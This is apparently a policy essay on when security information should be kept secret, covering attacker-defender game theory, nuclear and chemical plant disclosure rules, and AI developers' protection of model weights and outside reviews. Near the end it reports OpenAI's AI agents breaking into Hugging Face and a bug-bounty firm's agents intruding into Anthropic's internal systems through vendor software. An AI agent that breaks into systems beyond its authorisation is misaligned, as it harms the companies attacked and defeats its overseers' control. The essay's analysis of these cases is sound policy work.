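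The model is also difficult to apply. Shostack (2004), in *Swire on Disclosure*, objected that nobody can easily estimate how much attackers learn from an attempt, and that defenders who guess too low will make bad decisions. Swire replied that this was often true. Aitel (2004), of the security company Immunity, complained on a mailing list that Swire had confused attacking a computer with studying a program. Hackers can experiment on their own copy of a program for as long as they like before they attack anyone. That criticism strengthens the case for withholding detailed plans of a nuclear plant, because attackers cannot get their own copy of a reactor to study and a full set of drawings would be the closest substitute.

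### What attackers infer from the guards they see

Attackers can also learn from what a defender does. Suppose a company owns two plants. An attack on plant B would succeed 40 percent of the time. An attack on plant A would succeed 30 percent of the time, or 60 percent if A has a hidden weakness. Attackers think there is a one-in-four chance that A has the weakness, so they expect an attack on A to succeed 37.5 percent of the time, and they choose B.

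The company then discovers that A really is weak and sends extra guards, who lower the chance of a successful attack there from 60 to 50 percent. Attackers who see the guards and guess why they came will switch to A. The overall chance of a successful attack therefore rises from 40 to 50 percent, even though A is now stronger.

Powell (2007), in *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*, analysed this dilemma as a signalling game, in which one player's actions can reveal what that player knows. Powell found that secrecy generally matters more than protection when extra spending does no more good at a weak site than at a strong one. The defender then "pools", allocating resources the same way however weak a site is. The result may reverse when weak sites are easier to improve. If the extra guards had cut the figure at A to 20 percent, attackers would have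 stayed with B, and A would have been the harder target even if someone had leaked its weakness.

This argument supports the NRC's practice of not saying how serious a plant's "greater-than-Green" findings are, but it is weaker for faults that a licensee can repair quickly and completely.

In another model, openness helps the defender. In the draft paper *Choosing What to Protect* (2005), attackers can see how the defender distributes its resources, but the defender does not know which targets they prefer. Protecting one place makes attacks on the others more likely, so the defender can steer attackers, sometimes by leaving a place undefended. In the published version, Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson (2007) concluded that the defender would rather make its allocation public than keep it secret.

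The two results differ mainly because of what the attackers already know. *Secrecy and Deception at Equilibrium, with Applications to Anti-Terrorism Resource Allocation* (Zhuang and Bier, 2011) compares truthful disclosure, false disclosure and silence. If attackers know the defender's characteristics, including its costs and what it values, they can work out what it would choose, so hiding the choice gains nothing. If they do not, secrecy or deception can be strictly better, because attackers may mistake an attractive target for one not worth attacking.

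Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz (2010) extended this to repeated encounters in *Modeling secrecy and deception in a multiple-period attacker–defender signaling game*. In each period the defender spends money either on something short-lived, such as police patrols, or on capital defences that partly last into the next period. It then announces its choice truthfully, lies about it or says nothing. An attack against a defence of strength *e* succeeds with probability 1/(1 + *e*), so raising *e* from 1 to 3 cuts the chance from a half to a quarter. When attackers can see the previous period's defences, secrecy and deception help the defender for one period at most, because the attackers compare what the defender announced with what it did. The advantage can last longer when past defences stay hidden.

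Real licensees know far more about their guards than attackers do, so these models do not support publishing everything. A well-defended plant would gain by showing its strength, but attackers might then take another plant's silence as a sign of weakness. The Safeguards Information rules prevent this by making every licensee withhold the details. The models suggest that this secrecy protects the weakest plants most and reduces the strongest plants' ability to deter attacks.

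### Patrols that work when attackers know the odds

Guards can sometimes keep a secret as easily as cryptographers do. Suppose one patrol has to cover two gates, and an attack on a guarded gate fails. A successful attack does 3 units of damage at the north gate and 1 at the south gate. If the patrol always stands at the north gate, attackers use the south gate and do 1 unit of damage.

Now suppose a random draw sends the patrol to the north gate three nights in four. Attackers who choose the north gate find it unguarded a quarter of the time and can expect to do 0.75 units of damage (1/4 × 3). At the south gate they can also expect to do 0.75 (3/4 × 1). Even attackers who know these odds cannot do better than 0.75. If they knew each night's draw, however, they could always pick the unguarded gate and do 1.5 units on average, or 3 if they could wait for a night when the north gate was unguarded.

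The licensee could therefore publish the method and the odds without weakening its defense, as long as each night's draw stayed secret. This is Kerckhoffs's principle, with the draw as the key. Publication could even help, because outsiders could point out a mistake such as splitting the nights equally, which would let attackers expect 1.5 units at the north gate. Researchers call these problems Stackelberg security games. The defender commits to a random schedule, and the attacker studies it and then chooses a target. Solutions to these games have guided the protection of real infrastructure.

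The draw has to be properly random, though. Swire describes how German operators in the Second World War avoided Enigma settings that swapped a letter for its neighbour, which left Allied codebreakers with fewer combinations to try. Guards who avoid the windy side of the site could similarly make their patrols easier for attackers to predict.

### Weaknesses that nobody outside can see

The game theory above mostly concerns a defender deciding how to prevent attacks. Secrecy also affects how much a licensee decides to spend on protection. Shapiro and Siegel give the example of a chemical plant whose owner would pay to repair it after an attack but would probably not pay for all the illness, clean-up and lost business nearby. An owner who considers only its own costs will spend too little. The shortfall grows, they argue, when the public lacks the information to press for more and when regulators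 cannot publish their assessments, and both conditions hold for nuclear security.

They also describe a case in which openness exposed a flaw that officials had missed. Two outside analysts used published performance figures for fingerprint readers to study US-VISIT, a programme meant to stop known terrorists at the border. The analysts found that terrorists could evade it by making their fingerprints less legible, and that scanning more fingers of people with poor prints would largely solve the problem. The programme's managers had never considered this weakness, so they would not have known to ask for help. Giving a few experts security clearance in advance works better when officials already know the weakness.

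Even then, private warnings may not get a weakness fixed, because the experts who give them cannot create public pressure. Shapiro and Siegel report that the power industry became serious about stockpiling spare transformers only after many articles had described the shortage. The weakness had existed for some time before the articles appeared, though the timing does not prove that they caused the change.

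Officials have their own reasons to prefer secrecy. People will blame an official who releases a fact that attackers then use, but if attackers exploit a flaw that secrecy left unrepaired, the public may never learn that an official chose to keep it secret. An official could therefore refuse a disclosure that would make the public safer on balance.

### A worked example

Both effects fit into one calculation. Suppose an alarm system has a flaw and someone will attack the plant next year. The risk from the flaw is the chance that it still exists when the attackers arrive, multiplied by the chance that, if it does, they exploit it.

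Suppose a security flaw has a 0.4 probability of persisting under secrecy, because few people are pressing for a repair, and attackers have a 0.2 probability of exploiting it if it persists. The risk is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. Under openness, public pressure cuts the first probability to 0.1, but attackers can read about the flaw, so the second rises to 0.6. The risk is then 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. Openness is slightly safer in this example because it cuts the first probability by a factor of four and raises the second only by a factor of three.

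These numbers are invented, and small changes reverse the answer.

| Change | Risk under secrecy | Risk under openness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 | 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 |
| Publicity leads to fewer repairs | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |
| Attackers seldom find the flaw unaided | 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 | 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 |
| Inspectors get flaws repaired without publicity | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 |
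| An insider tells the attackers about the flaw | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 | 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 |

Secrecy works best when inspectors are effective, because openness then adds no pressure for repairs. If a regulator cut its inspections and the chance that a flaw persisted rose back from 0.1 to 0.4, the risk under secrecy would rise from 0.02 to 0.08, and openness would again be safer. In 2026 the NRC decided to halve its security inspection effort and eventually hand the exercises to licensees. These decisions weaken its argument for withholding the results, unless licensees turn out to be equally good at finding and correcting their own faults.

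Secrecy hurts the defender when attackers have help from an insider. These attackers know about a security flaw whether or not anyone publishes it, so secrecy hides it only from the people who might demand a repair.

### Disclosure after repair

A licensee could also keep a flaw secret while repairing it and publish an account afterward. Attackers get no help while the flaw exists, so their chance of exploiting it stays at 0.2. The licensee has a reason to hurry because the public will eventually learn how long the repair took. If that lowers the chance that the flaw persists from 0.4 to 0.2, the risk is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, which is lower than under either secrecy or openness in the original example.

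Security researchers who find a software flaw often tell the company first and the public once a patch is ready. Swire thought this delay made sense because knowledge of a new attack often spreads slowly, even among hackers. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) found that attacks spread faster and further after full disclosure of a flaw than after limited disclosure.

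But a promise to publish after repair can backfire, because a licensee that would find the account embarrassing can postpone publication by postponing the repair. If this raises the chance that the flaw persists to 0.5, the risk is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, which is worse than under permanent secrecy. The NRC's rule on corrected weaknesses has a mild form of this problem, because it allows disclosure after a repair but never requires it.

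A deadline would help. The regulator could publish an account when the licensee finishes the repair or after a fixed number of months, whichever comes first. For a dangerous flaw, the deadline could instead trigger a report to a congressional committee or an order to post more guards, so that attackers would not benefit from the licensee's delay.

If other plants have the same flaw, the regulator should wait to publish until they have repaired it too, or leave out the details that would identify it. Otherwise the chance that attackers exploit the flaw at those plants could rise from 0.2 to 0.6.

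### What the calculation leaves out

The example assumes that an attack will happen, but disclosure can make an attack more or less likely. The 2004 version of Swire's model includes deterrence among the effects of disclosure. If published evidence of strong defences halved the number of attacks, the risk under openness would fall from 0.06 to 0.03. If news of a flaw doubled the number of attacks, the risk would rise to 0.12. Deterrence at one plant may also shift attacks to another plant or to a chemical works.

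Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues showed in *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* that a defender who learns from past attacks can compete with one who tries to anticipate new ones, even against attackers who know the defence completely. But nuclear plants have almost no attacks to learn from except mock ones.

Because attacks are rare, the probabilities are also nearly impossible to check. If the chance of an attack on a plant is one in 1,000 a year, raising the attacker's chance of success from 0.06 to 0.08 adds an average of one successful attack every 50,000 years. If such an attack did $566 billion of damage, the top of the range in the 1997 study of pool fires, the difference would still cost about $11 million a year on average. A regulator could follow the worse policy for a century without seeing any evidence that it was worse.

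Attackers could cause the same catastrophe through a flaw they read about or through one that stayed secret and unrepaired. Some people would reject the averaging and put avoiding a catastrophe above almost everything else, which is reasonable, but they could not choose between secrecy and openness on that basis alone.

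## Do attackers use public information?

The case for secrecy depends on attackers reading what the government publishes and finding it useful. There is little evidence on this, because few people have attacked nuclear plants or similar sites, and those who plan attacks seldom explain how they did their research. The most systematic study examined public information rather than attackers.

### What RAND found in federal maps and databases

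After September 11, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which makes maps for the US military and intelligence services, commissioned a study of whether terrorists could use the geographic information that federal agencies published. RAND, a non-profit research organisation, carried out the study and published it as *Mapping the Risks* in 2004.

One group of researchers planned imaginary attacks on American infrastructure, military bases and cultural sites to see what information the attackers would need. Another group searched more than 5,000 federal websites and found 465 programmes and offices, at 30 agencies, that published geographic information. From their datasets, it chose the 629 that seemed most likely to be sensitive, so the share useful to attackers was probably higher in this sample than in federal data as a whole.

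The researchers then rated each dataset's usefulness. A "high" rating meant that an attack would be impossible without the dataset, and "medium" meant that it could help but was not necessary. They also searched more than 300 other sources, such as trade journals, local government websites and commercial maps, for the same information, and considered what a visitor to the site could see in person. For one offshore oil platform in a federal registry, they found the location and water depth on a commercial chart and a picture on a diving magazine's website.

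| Stage | Datasets | Share of sample |
|---|---|---|
| Examined | 629 | 100% |
| Seemed relevant at first glance | 493 | 78% |
| Potentially useful to an attacker | 36 | 6% |
| Useful and hard to find elsewhere | 4 | 0.6% |
| Essential to an attack | 0 | 0% |

The figure fell from 78 to 6 percent when the data specialists reviewed the datasets with colleagues who knew how attackers choose and study targets. An official who screens documents without such help could easily withhold far too much.

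Agencies had already withdrawn the four significant datasets or put them behind passwords. They had also withdrawn 35 others that RAND did not consider significant, so about nine in ten of the withdrawals it identified probably did little for security. The researchers accepted that these 35 withdrawals may have been prudent just after the attacks, but thought the agencies should review them.

RAND explained the low numbers by distinguishing between choosing a target and planning an attack on it. General facts, such as a site's location, are enough to choose a target and are available almost everywhere. Planning requires detailed, current information, which agencies seldom publish. Attackers would usually prefer to go and look for themselves. If they still lacked information they needed, they could change their method or target, while the defender would have to block every source.

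Nuclear plants are partly an exception, because outsiders can watch them from a distance but cannot walk in. The researchers gave the detailed layout of a nuclear plant and its main components as an example of information with few alternative sources. They also made an exception for hidden weak points in networks such as the power grid.

The ratings were the researchers' judgements, and no attacker tested them. The public version leaves out the detailed attack analyses behind the ratings, so readers have to trust RAND much as they have to trust the NRC. The researchers also could not open two of the four significant datasets because they were password-protected. They did not examine records that agencies withhold under FOIA, so the study provides no direct evidence about documents such as a plant's security plan.

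### What plotters are known to have used

Mohamed Atta, who led the September 11 hijackers, considered crashing an airliner into a nuclear plant he had seen during practice flights near New York. According to the 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks, Atta told a fellow plotter, Ramzi Binalshibh, about the idea when they met in Spain in July 2001.

The other pilots disliked the idea. They believed the airspace around the plant was restricted, which would make reconnaissance flights impossible and the plane more likely to be shot down. Al-Qaeda's leaders had not approved the target, and it had little symbolic value. Lyman, who presumes the plant was Indian Point, points out that the plotters were wrong about the airspace.

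Uncertainty about defences can therefore help to deter an attack, even when the defences don't exist. But official secrecy probably contributed little in this case. The plotters could have discovered their mistake about flight restrictions, which appear on charts that any pilot can buy. Secrecy may have contributed more to their fear of being shot down, since charts don't show how the military would respond to a hijacked plane. The uncertainty also helped only because the plotters overestimated the defences, and they might have gone ahead if they had underestimated them.

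This account depends on what Binalshibh told interrogators after his capture, and the commission could not question him itself. The account also gives several reasons for dropping the target but does not show which mattered most.

The hijackers did much of their research by observation. Atta and two other pilots took cross-country flights in first class, each on the type of airliner he would later hijack. Atta told Binalshibh that two more plotters had rented small aircraft and flown near the Pentagon. This is the behaviour RAND expected, because the plotters wanted to know what flight crews actually did and could learn that by sitting near the cockpit.

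Public maps played a part in a more recent plot against the power grid. In February 2023 federal prosecutors charged Brandon Russell and Sarah Clendaniel with conspiring to attack electrical substations around Baltimore. The prosecutors said Russell had posted links to open-source maps showing where substations were. Clendaniel pleaded guilty in 2024, and a jury convicted Russell in 2025.

The maps gave general information useful for choosing a target. Removing them would have slowed the search, but anyone can see a substation from the road. The case is known in detail because the plotters were talking to an FBI informant. Someone who reads documents at home and tells no one may leave no evidence for a court, so court records may understate how much attackers read.

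### Worst-case scenarios for chemical plants

The Clean Air Act required about 15,000 facilities with dangerous chemicals to estimate how far a worst-case release would spread and how many people lived within that distance. In the late 1990s, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) planned to put the estimates online. The FBI objected that anyone in the world could then search them anonymously for the best place to attack. In August 1999, Congress exempted the estimates from FOIA for at least a year and ordered studies of the risks and benefits of publishing them.

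The Department of Justice (2000) studied the risks and was most worried about the distances and population figures, because they would let someone compare thousands of sites and choose the one where a release would do the most harm. Nobody had yet caused such a release deliberately in the United States, but the department cited two recent plots that law enforcement had stopped.

Critics replied that the people in those two plots had personal knowledge of the facilities they targeted. The Department of Justice and EPA answered in *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2000) that the plots showed criminals in the United States had considered such attacks. That was true, but the plots are not evidence that publication would make attacks more likely. If anything, they suggest that attackers tend to choose places they already know.

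Facilities had reported about 1,900 serious accidents in five years, with 33 deaths and 8,300 injuries. The EPA, which studied the benefits of publicity, expected it to make facilities safer, because factories that the press had named as bad polluters had cut their emissions more than others. Industry commenters thought that economics and regulation explained most of the fall. The Department of Justice and the EPA admitted that they could not estimate how many deaths any policy would prevent or cause. They were weighing accidents that happened every year against an attack that had never happened but could be much worse.

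Their compromise, issued in August 2000, relied on reading rooms. As proposed, anyone could visit one of at least 50 federal rooms, read the estimates for up to ten facilities a month and take notes, but not make copies. People could also type an address into a website to check whether it might be in the danger zone of at least one facility.

At ten facilities a month, one person would need 125 years to read all 15,000 estimates, but a resident could read those for the two nearest plants in one visit. The rule was a sensible response to the risk the Justice Department had identified because it made comparison very difficult while keeping local facts available.

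The reading rooms probably deterred many more residents than terrorists. The EPA's own study had found that people seldom ask for paper records. The roughly 3,200 local emergency committees that held information on hazardous chemicals received only about 3,500 requests a year in total. Federal regulations still require at least 50 reading rooms.

The same dispute returned in April 2025, when the EPA took down an online tool that gave the public data on nearly 12,000 facilities, including their safety records and the substances they handled. The American Chemistry Council and other industry groups had asked for its removal on security grounds, according to Environmental Health News' *EPA removes public access to chemical plant hazard data amid industry pressure*. EPA administrator Lee Zeldin said the 2024 rule on chemical accidents made facilities "more vulnerable to attack".

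Two former federal chemical-security officials supported this view in a comment published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. They described alarm at facilities and among law enforcement when the EPA required high-risk plants to disclose information that many had treated as protected. EDGI (2026), a group that monitors federal environmental data, objected that the EPA had not substantiated its security argument. The officials' account is good evidence that people responsible for security were worried, but it does not show that any attacker had used the data.

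In February 2026 the EPA proposed a rule, with public comments due by 10 April. It would remove the map from the public database and let people search only by county or facility name, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker*. Like the reading rooms, this would leave individual records available but make it harder to compare plants across the country. A resident could still search a county, but would have to work out which of its plants were close to home.

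### Combining scattered facts with AI

Critics told the government in 2000 that anyone could calculate similar estimates from information that was already public. The Department of Justice and EPA agreed that this was possible, but said it would take "significant effort and know-how". Their case for withholding the official figures depended on the calculation being difficult, and AI tools that can search, read and calculate make it easier.

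RAND's search of federal websites took several months of staff time, and an AI agent could now do much of that reading far faster. The researchers also left out the mosaic effect, which is what someone might learn by combining sources. Their finding that few datasets were dangerous on their own may therefore be less reassuring today than it was in 2004.

If anyone can easily rebuild an official compilation, withholding it achieves less. To withhold the scattered facts as well, officials would have to restrict thousands of ordinary documents, many of which already exist in copies they do not control. For some cases, the NRC's 2004 guidance had already suggested changing a plant's security instead, on the assumption that attackers have the information.

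AI tools can combine only facts that someone has recorded, and old documents do not show whether a guard is awake tonight or whether the licensee moved a camera last week. Their results may also be wrong. In 2000 the agencies noted that outsiders' estimates of chemical releases were often mistaken because their data were incomplete or inaccurate. Such errors matter less to someone choosing among chemical plants, who needs only a rough ranking, than to someone planning a route through a guarded building.

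The NRC could measure how much AI helps people work out a nuclear plant's protected security details from public information. It could give two groups of cleared testers the same public sources, let only one group use AI tools, and have plant staff check how many protected details each group worked out correctly. Publishing the difference between the groups would show the public how serious the problem is without revealing the details.

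### General facts and unique details

None of the four plots described here is known to have depended on a document that only the government could supply. But with only four cases, even if they were a random sample of plots, the true share that depended on such a document could be as high as 53 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. They are not a random sample, since investigators know most about plotters who were careless or who went through with an attack.

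Deterrence is even harder to observe. Someone who gave up because they could not find a floor plan would probably never be noticed, so the record would look much the same whether withholding floor plans had stopped nobody or a dozen people.

The evidence is strong enough, however, to treat general facts and unique details differently. RAND recommended asking whether information would help an attacker, whether the attacker could easily get it elsewhere, and what the public would lose if it were withheld. Attackers can easily find a nuclear plant's location elsewhere, so the NRC gained very little by withholding documents for containing coordinates. A drawing of the rooms that contain vital pumps is useful to an attacker, hard to get elsewhere and of little interest to most residents, so it is a good candidate for secrecy.

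Mock attack results are a harder case. A current list of results by plant would allow the kind of comparison that worried the Justice Department in 2000, but that concern applies much less to old results from plants that have since fixed their faults.

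## Checking AI developers' security without publishing it

The companies that train the most capable AI models have much the same problem as nuclear licensees. They want outsiders to believe that nobody can steal their models, but fully describing their defences would help a thief. Unlike nuclear plants, these companies are under constant attack and keep changing their software. No single US agency sets their security requirements and inspects their compliance, as the NRC does for nuclear power plants.

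### What a thief would take

The main target is a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model. Someone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Copying leaves the original weights in place, so the developer may not notice the theft as it would a missing fuel assembly. The developer may also have several copies to guard. According to *Security*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, weights are sometimes still on researchers' own computers and laptops as well as in data centres.

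Training methods are harder to protect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) describes them as scattered across code, documents, messages and people's expertise. An employee can give one away in a short conversation, or by leaving it on a screen where a visitor can read it. Ordinary business systems matter too, because staff discuss their work in them and a thief may find a password there that gives access to something more valuable.

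### Five levels of attacker

RAND's 2024 report on model weights, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, ranks a company's security by the strongest attacker it could probably stop.

| Security level | Attacker it should stop | Approximate size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional making an opportunistic attempt | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
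| 3 | A cybercrime syndicate or an insider | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state cyber agency on a standard operation | 100 experts, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion |

The report also lists 38 ways to attack the weights and estimates which attackers could use each one, according to *Securing AI Model Weights* by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-authored the report.

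For a nuclear plant, the figures in the last column would be Safeguards Information. RAND could publish them because they describe attackers in general and do not reveal which ones a particular company could stop. The figures also let a company promise something more definite than "strong security". A company that claims level 3 is claiming that it could probably stop ten experts with a million dollars.

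RAND's 2026 report applies the same approach to training methods, with 44 kinds of attack and five matching levels. RAND calls this framework "descriptive rather than prescriptive". It describes what a company would need to stop a given attacker, but not which attackers the company should be able to stop. The NRC makes that choice for nuclear plants when it sets the design basis threat (DBT), but nobody has made it for American AI developers.

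Other organisations are turning the levels into detailed requirements. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) begins with the parts of level 5 that a company must plan years ahead, such as constructing buildings and buying hardware. An agenda from NIST (2026), the US standards agency, lists July workshop talks on that standard, on a RAND standard for level 3 and on a framework from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST also published a draft, Guo and Tomlinson's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), and took comments until 25 September.

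Existing data centre standards do not fit AI well. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* explains that monitoring tools made for ordinary offices may not keep up with the volume of data, and that a company may hesitate to shut down a compromised system because idle computers are expensive. Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* reports that the European standards body ETSI has issued requirements for AI computing platforms. All of these standards are voluntary for an American developer.

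### What developers say about themselves

Developers publish their intentions and some of their controls, but little about results. In May 2025 Anthropic announced stricter protection for the weights of its model Claude Opus 4. It said the measures were aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. They included requiring two people to authorise access to the weights, letting only approved programs run on staff computers and limiting how fast data can leave the network.

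That last control works even if thieves know about it, because weights are very large files. For example, if the limit were one megabyte a second, copying a terabyte would take more than 11 days, which gives the defenders time to notice. A company can safely disclose that it uses such a control, but it should not publish the exact rate that triggers an alarm.

The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommends a RAND security level for the weights of models with particular dangerous capabilities. It gives more detail than Anthropic's document about the attackers the company had in mind, but less about the company's controls. Neither document includes anything like the NRC's annual totals for mock attacks.

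Outside rankings do not make up for the lack of published security information. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, with OpenAI and Google DeepMind also near the top. The institute, an advocacy group, grades companies in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. Protection against theft is not one of them, so a good grade is not evidence that a company's model weights are safe from theft.

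### What California requires

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. It applies most fully to "large frontier developers", which have annual revenues above $500 million and have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) gives such a company four main duties to disclose information:

1. It must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which covers how it protects unreleased weights from theft or tampering by outsiders and its own staff.
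2. With each new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and say how far outside evaluators were involved.
3. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months.
4. It must report a "critical safety incident" to that office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

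SB 53 lets the company black out parts of its published documents to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The company must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. This is better than the nuclear rules in one way, because readers learn that something is missing and why. But the company makes the redactions itself, and the law gives no agency a routine right to read the full text. The attorney general could presumably demand it in a lawsuit.

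A company that violates its own framework, or makes a materially false statement about following it, can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This gives companies a reason to follow their frameworks, but also a reason to write them vaguely. A company that promises "appropriate access controls" is much less likely to violate its framework than one that promises two-person authorisation. The NRC had the same problem in the 1990s, when it judged plants only against their own security plans.

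SB 53 also does not require developers to report every theft of model weights. Suppose a developer discovers that someone has copied the weights of an unreleased model, but nobody has been hurt. The developer may not lie about the theft, but it does not have to tell the state, because theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The duty to report would begin only if the thief used the model to injure someone and the developer found out, which might be too late to prevent further harm.

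Even when a company reports an incident, the public learns little. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary without company names, so Californians will get totals much like those the NRC gives for mock attacks.

### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar but gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report an incident. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

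The European Union deals with theft more directly. Companies can voluntarily sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A company that signs the safety and security chapter must state which attackers it intends to stop, including non-state outsiders and insiders. It must also report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, including theft of the weights, to the EU's AI Office within five days, even if no one has been hurt.

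The code is weaker on publication. Signatories give the AI Office their full framework, but publish summaries only where these are needed to assess or reduce serious risks. They can leave out anything that would weaken their security or reveal commercial secrets. As in the nuclear system, the regulator can therefore learn much more than the public.

### The audit that California dropped

An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030. The auditor would have checked whether the company was substantially following its own safety and security protocol and sent the attorney general a summary within 30 days, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee says this requirement was removed as one of several changes made to address opponents' concerns. The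 final law requires a company to describe its approach to using outside assessors but does not require it to use any.

The public would have seen little of the audits, because the draft exempted the summaries from the public records law, but the state would have received a yearly opinion from someone other than the company.

Some researchers want audits to be graded so that readers know how thorough they were. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposed four assurance levels. The lowest is an audit of limited duration, and the highest involves continuous checks designed to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. Such grades would have been useful for nuclear exercises too.

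### What outside reviewers can see and publish

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, carried out several reviews for developers in 2026. These examined the behaviour of AI systems rather than protection against theft, but a security reviewer would have to negotiate the same kinds of terms.

METR examined Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* records that Anthropic shared a draft of its internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark each place where its conclusions relied on evidence that readers could not see.

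Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a wider pilot, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each company received a private report and could decide which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed, but METR says none had editorial control over the public version.

The terms were tighter when OpenAI asked METR to study a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, another research group, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. OpenAI chose the dates they could study. The scope excluded a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure and the company's plans for preventing another incident. METR took no payment, though it accepted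 computing credits worth about $400,000 for its experiments.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. In return, METR could describe the terms of the work and state at the top whether OpenAI had removed anything important to the report's conclusions. METR reported no such removals beyond those noted in the text. The NRC could adopt this simple and valuable practice for nuclear reviews. Readers still have to trust METR, but they don't have to guess whether the redactions hide a main finding.

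METR depends on good relations with developers, and it worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators. It acknowledged that this concern had affected some of its decisions about drafting and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions. The GAO has less reason to worry about this because it has a legal right of access to the NRC.

Members of Congress were not satisfied with the arrangement. In September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI why it had provided data for only a limited period and whether it had refused the investigators anything. Representative Casar's office (2026) complained that OpenAI had not released the logs Casar had asked for and had instead referred to its own publications and the outside assessments. A letter from one member is only a request, and without a statute like the one that entitles congressional committees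 to the NRC's secrets, lawmakers would need a subpoena to compel disclosure.

METR has since called for independent investigations that also look for the causes of an incident and check whether the developer's remedies would work. Checking the remedies would address the largest gap in the July terms. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that a full investigation might take weeks or months, and that shorter ones would establish the basic facts sooner.

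### The intrusion at Anthropic

In October 2026 the start-up Cathedral said its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours. Former members of the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency founded Cathedral, which sells AI security tools. It was working under Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which invites outsiders to look for flaws. The fullest account is 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news report based on the Washington Post's reading of Cathedral's draft.

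The agents got in through other companies' software that Anthropic used for administration and sales. They reached meeting records, salary details and staff chats about advanced AI models. Cathedral argued that this showed a serious mismatch between new methods of attack and the defences around some of America's most sensitive technology.

Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but described it as limited, as Chowdhary (2026) also reported in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*. It said Cathedral had first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software, and that the agents never reached model weights, the code of its AI systems or customers' conversations. Its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic cut off access the same day. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger, breaking the programme's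 rules and not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with good research practice.

Each company had a reason to favor its own account, since Cathedral sells protection against such attacks and Anthropic wants customers to trust it. Alex Stamos, the security chief of another AI company, read Cathedral's draft at the newspaper's request. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its outside suppliers better, though the problem is common and difficult. His opinion carries more weight than either company's, but he based it on Cathedral's report and did not have a full record from Anthropic.

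Anthropic's strongest point is that the weights were safe. But the chats about advanced models are where RAND would expect training methods to leak, and neither company has said how much a rival could have learned from them. A few days of failed attempts on Anthropic's own software are also weak evidence of how well it would withstand level 3 attackers, who would have months to try.

The speed of the intrusion is also a problem for RAND's scale, whose 2024 figures measure attackers by people, time and money. AI agents let a small team do more with the same resources. A company that could stop a million-dollar operation in 2024 may not be able to stop one today, so any claim to have reached a level on the scale should include a date.

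### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, Mikita Balesni had also worked on it, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct that broke its rules on handling information (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It did not give details or connect the dismissals with METR.

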